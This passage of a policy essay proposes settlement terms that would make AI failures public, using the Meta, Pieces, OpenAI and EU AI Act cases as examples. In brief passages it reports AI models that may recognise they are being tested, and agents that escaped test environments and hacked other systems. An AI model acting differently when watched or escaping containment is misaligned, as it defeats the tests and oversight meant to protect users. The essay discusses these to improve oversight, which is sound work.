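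The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18, which include:

- a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 am, which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no like counts and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that an algorithm hasn't personalised
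- a reply within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems, records and staff, except legally privileged material. It will report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general, and the public will get summaries. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the auditor will check compliance for five years, whereas JURIST reports that most of Meta's obligations last for ten. If both are right, the states will have to check compliance themselves for the last five years.

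### What outsiders can learn from it

The auditor will assess how effective the safety features are and how Meta implements them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. If the public summaries include those results, they could answer the fifth question in the test for usable safety knowledge, which none of the seven AI settlements answered.

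Some of the results could be useful to AI developers. Meta has to detect users under 18, as does any chatbot developer that offers teenagers a safer version of its product. Gioino mentions reports of children drawing facial hair on themselves to fool software that estimates age. An auditor could measure how often Meta's system classifies a 15-year-old as an adult and how often it classifies an adult as a child. Other developers could use both error rates to choose a method. Critics could also use them, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, which objects that the settlement will subject every user to invasive age checks.

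It will be harder to tell which of the other changes work, because Meta is making many of them within a few months. If teenagers sleep better next year, the cause could be the night-time block, the daily limit, the muted notifications or something outside the settlement. Meta could have separated these effects by introducing the changes in different regions at different times, although some teenagers would then have waited longer for protection. A staggered start would also have tested whether prompting users to take breaks is effective, which the child-advocacy group Fairplay doubts.

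The auditor also sees only one company's platforms. Meta says that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, so the auditor could record a fall in Instagram use and miss a rise in TikTok use.

Outsiders will learn little from the settlement about what caused the alleged harm. In June the judge found that the two sides disputed the facts about harmful design and deception, and the settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide them. EPIC notes that the states' claims relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications, which the states obtained through discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence. Much of what the public knows about the platforms' effects therefore comes from the litigation rather than the settlement.

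The national settlement also leaves out the protection most directly about AI, a ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. New Mexico took Meta to trial separately and won, and its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that the state had secured a direct ban on such conversations. In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, the legal scholar Calvert (2026) replies to critics in general that no party to a settlement gets everything it wanted. That is a fair defence of the deal, but New Mexico's result shows that a trial can sometimes produce stronger terms.

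### Paying for competitors to follow

Meta will pay about $5.3 billion, roughly 30% of the total, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures, including a one-hour daily limit, and together pay the same amount. If they do, Meta will also cut its own daily limit to one hour and extend the night-time block. Meta (2026) publicly called on both companies to join. Calvert told Scientific American (*Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*) that both companies have every incentive to join rather than face a lawsuit from the states.

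This is an inventive way to influence companies that didn't sign the settlement, because the states have billions of dollars riding on whether the other two adopt the same measures. But the payment doesn't depend on whether the measures work, so a useless time limit would spread as readily as a good one. An AI settlement could instead release the money when competitors publish their results on a common safety test, which would spread information without making everyone copy an unproven fix.

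### Seven terms and the objections to them

An agency could ask an AI company for any of the following terms without asking it to admit that it broke the law.

**Published technical findings** answer the first two questions, what failed and why. The company and the agency would jointly choose an engineer to write an account of the failure, as detailed as the SEC's account of Knight Capital's. The investigation is the main cost. A company that has been sued may have investigated already, but often through its lawyers, who can keep the results privileged. The settlement should therefore require a new account rather than ask the company to release an old one.

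Companies will object that the account would reveal trade secrets. But other developers usually need to know how the product failed, not how to build it. The FTC, for example, described the flaw in Messenger Kids in a few sentences. The company should be able to propose redactions, but an independent reviewer should decide on each one. Otherwise the published version could resemble Facebook's privacy assessment, which had nearly all the specific problems blacked out.

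**Failure rates, together with the test method,** answer the third question. The unit in which a rate is reported matters as much as the number. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations, and each conversation carries the same risk, someone who has 300 conversations a year has about a 3% chance of getting at least one. A company could truthfully advertise the rate per conversation, but parents would want to know the risk per year.

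A company might prefer a trial to a settlement that requires it to measure and publish its failure rate, because testing costs money and the company will look worse than a competitor that has never measured its own rate. Publishing the test method too makes the comparison less unfair, because hospitals, school districts and other large customers can then ask every supplier for the same figure.

**A dated incident log** helps answer the first and third questions. Each entry would give the date, the model version, what the product was doing, what went wrong and how someone noticed.

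Privacy is the main objection. An entry such as "Version 4.2 left a penicillin allergy out of a discharge summary, and a nurse noticed before treatment" identifies nobody. A teenager's conversation about suicide is much harder to publish, because the details that would help an engineer might also let a classmate recognise the child. The log could leave out the text and give the type of failure and the number of messages before it appeared, but engineers would lose some useful evidence.

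A company can also keep its log empty by not looking for failures, so it should have to record how many conversations it checked. A company with millions of users could check a random sample of conversations and log every reported failure above a set severity.

**A monitor's public summary** can answer the fourth question, what the company changed, and sometimes the fifth. The company pays the monitor, which could be a heavy burden for a start-up. Critics usually object that employees will be less candid, a problem Volkswagen's settlements partly addressed by separating public reports from confidential ones. The agency should also specify in advance what the summary must contain, such as the date of each change, the test results, and any recommendation the company refused. Otherwise, the monitor could simply write that the company had made progress.

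**Retests after the fix** answer the fifth question. If a fault appeared in 20 of 1,000 test conversations before the repair and in five of 1,000 new ones afterwards, the drop is unlikely to be chance. Rare faults, such as those at the rates Pieces advertised, need far more testing. If a fault used to appear once in 10,000 conversations, it takes about 30,000 without a failure to show that the fix helped. Software can run and grade that many chatbot conversations fairly cheaply, but the cost rises steeply if a doctor has to read each answer.

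A good test result may be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested, as newer Claude models may have done. The monitor can write new test cases, keep them secret and compare the results with records of ordinary use. These steps don't eliminate the problem, so the published result should include how often the model appeared to suspect a test.

The agency also has to decide what happens when a repair fails. It should require the company to publish the failure and try again, and treat only skipping the test or hiding the result as a breach of the settlement. If failing the retest were also a breach, the company would have a strong reason to bargain for an easy test.

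**Researcher access** helps most with finding the causes of failures, because outsiders may test explanations that the company has overlooked or would rather avoid. Meta's settlement will create a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American. How much it discovers will depend partly on whether its researchers can use the platforms' own data.

To study AI, researchers would need computing time, staff to help them and sometimes access to sensitive records. They might also find ways to defeat a model's safeguards, and criminals could use those methods. Software security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a settlement could adopt the same delay. The company could ask researchers to remove personal data, but should have no veto over their conclusions.

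**Depositing the answers in a shared database** would let people compare cases, as the anaesthetists did with insurance claims. Somebody would have to design a standard form for AI failures, pay for the database and check the entries.

Anonymity is harder to achieve than in medicine. This is a serious objection for confidential settlements like Character.AI's, where the parties might agree to a deposit only if it is delayed and leaves out the conversations themselves. It matters less for public settlements, because people already know which company signed them.

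All seven terms make settling less attractive to the company. For example, a company might expect to lose $15 million by going to trial. If the tests would cost it $2 million and it expects to lose another $4 million in business when the results are published, it will pay at most $9 million in cash. The agency therefore gives up as much as $6 million of the fine to get the information. It may find that worthwhile, but an agency with a weak case has little of a fine to give up.

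An agency that can't get every term it wants should probably ask first for a measured failure rate and a retest. Journalists, complaints and recall notices sometimes reveal what failed, but outsiders rarely get evidence that a repair worked.

### The Pieces agreement, redrafted

Texas's 2024 agreement with Pieces left competitors without a definition of a severe error, a measured error rate or an example of a faulty summary. A new version could keep the original terms, including the absence of a fine, and add these clauses:

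1. Within 30 days, Pieces publishes its definitions of an error, a severe error and a critical error, with invented examples of each.
2. At the same time, it publishes how it calculated the rates it advertised: the version of the software, how many summaries it checked, who checked them and how many errors of each class they found.
3. Within six months, clinicians approved by the state compare 10,000 randomly chosen summaries from at least three hospitals with the patients' records. Two clinicians read each summary, and a third settles disagreements. They work inside the hospitals and take away only counts and descriptions of the errors.
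4. Pieces publishes the results and explains the likely cause of each common type of error.
5. Pieces repairs the most serious types and publishes a dated list of its changes. Within a year of signing, the clinicians check another 10,000 summaries, and Pieces publishes those results too.
6. A bad result does not break the agreement, but failing to run a test or publish its results does. Nothing that Pieces publishes counts as an admission of liability.
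7. Neither side may end the agreement before Pieces publishes the second set of results.

The first test couldn't confirm the advertised rate of less than 1 in 100,000, but it could show that the rate was wrong. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the clinicians would find two or more severe errors in only about one in 200 such tests, so finding two would be strong evidence against Pieces's claim. If they found none, the true rate would probably be below about 1 in 3,300, but that limit is still about 30 times the advertised one.

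At ten minutes per reading, two readings of 10,000 summaries would take about 3,300 hours. If clinicians cost $150 an hour, the test would cost about $500,000, slightly less than the median payment in Troutman's state cases. Texas could reasonably have accepted this test in place of a fine. A test of 2,000 summaries would cost about $100,000 and could still distinguish a severe error rate of 1 in 90 from one of 1 in 90,000, since clinicians would expect to find about 22 severe errors at the first rate and probably none at the second.

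| Question | 2024 agreement | Redrafted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What failed? | No answer | Types of error, with examples |
| What was the cause? | No answer | Pieces' own explanation of each common type |
| How often did it fail? | No measured rate | Counts from 10,000 summaries, with definitions |
| What did the company change? | Disclosures to customers | Disclosures and a dated list of repairs |
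| What evidence is there that the change worked? | None | A second test of 10,000 summaries |

The answer about causes would be the least reliable, because Pieces would write it and might blame the hospitals' records for its software's mistakes. Outside researchers could check the answer, but more people would then see patients' data. The state could reasonably do without an outside check for a company and a dispute of this size.

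Pieces might have refused these terms, since it maintained that the case was only about how it reported its figures. But a company that trusts its figures could benefit from an independent test by advertising a good result. Texas could also have pointed to the penalties it would otherwise seek in court.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

The next large opportunity for such terms may come from the lawsuits that eight states brought against OpenAI in mid-October 2026. Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a separate case under state consumer-protection law. The states have not yet proved their allegations.

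Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, the authorities or friends, according to Levy. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average.

We can learn little from that average about the teenagers most at risk. If 95% of teenagers spent five minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 5% spent three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes. A settlement could require OpenAI to publish how use is distributed and how often the model fails in very long conversations.

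Arizona's allegation is also specific enough to test. A tester could run 1,000 conversations in which a user who appears to be 14 mentions self-harm, and count how often the chatbot discourages the user from telling an adult. Other developers could run the same test on their own products. OpenAI told Levy that it wanted to work with states on policies that apply to the whole industry. A public test would fit that aim, although developers would not have to use it.

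The states may settle for much less. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* presents the case as one about deception, and the FTC's deception cases against Evolv and Workado ended in orders that mostly restrict advertising. If the states follow that pattern, OpenAI could change how it describes ChatGPT's safety without publishing anything about how often the safeguards fail.

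The Meta case took two years and ten months from complaint to judgment. At the same pace, the OpenAI cases would end in August 2029, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models in question several times by then. The states could ask OpenAI now to preserve those models, their safety settings and the test results, so that an engineer can still reproduce the failures when the parties settle. Storing old models is cheap compared with training them, but any stored conversations would need strict privacy protection.

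Eight separate cases could also end in eight agreements, each with its own test method. Nearly all the states signed one agreement with Meta, so they can coordinate. A single test would cost OpenAI less and be more useful to everyone else.

### Binding commitments in the European Union

The EU's AI Act allows for a form of negotiated outcome. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

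If the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk, the provider can use the dialogue to offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission may then make the commitments binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The procedure doesn't require the provider to admit a violation or the Commission to find one.

Article 93 also doesn't require the Commission to publish the commitments, the evidence behind them or the results. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, does require the Commission to publish the main content of its decisions on commitments. Under the AI Act, officials must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A provider could therefore agree to repair a dangerous model without other developers learning what was wrong with it.

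The Commission can avoid that by accepting only commitments that include publication. It has some leverage, since it can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't explicitly list breaking a commitment as grounds for a fine, though it does list failing to comply with a measure the Commission has requested. The decision should therefore state what happens if the provider misses a test or withholds a report.

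The procedure may soon get its first important use. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act.

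That legal doubt gives both sides a reason to negotiate. The Commission could lose a contested case, and the companies could face a long investigation even if they won. Commitments could require the companies to publish how many test runs they examined, how the agents escaped and whether new containment measures stopped the same behaviour. The companies should delay describing weaknesses that other laboratories still share until those laboratories have had time to fix them. But if the two sides settle without a ruling on the exemption, other developers still won't know whether the Act covers their tests.

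### Who could cancel the terms

Settlements differ in who can end them. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr a year later, under new leadership, and Texas and Pieces can rescind their assurance by agreement. A promise to publish test results in the third year does little good if the parties can drop it before then.

Meta's settlement is harder to undo. The courts that enter the consent judgments can enforce or modify them, as JURIST reports, so Meta needs a judge's permission to change its obligations. A newly elected attorney general in one state can't give up the rights of the other states. But Meta could argue that circumstances have changed, and the states could decide together not to oppose it. Congress could also pass a law that overrides some of the terms. The settlement gives private individuals no right to sue if Meta breaks it, so parents can't enforce it if the states stop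 doing so.

The EU's courts can annul the Commission's decisions under Article 93. The article doesn't set out when the Commission may reopen a case or release a provider from its commitments, so the decision itself should.

An agency can protect the most useful information by requiring it early. If Pieces had published its definitions and first results within six months, a later attorney general could have ended Pieces' remaining duties but could not have taken back figures that competitors already had. Retests can't all come early, because each new version of a model may bring back the old fault. The agency could require the company to prepay for several years of retests, with an independent body holding the money and the test cases. The agreement should also bind any buyer of the product.
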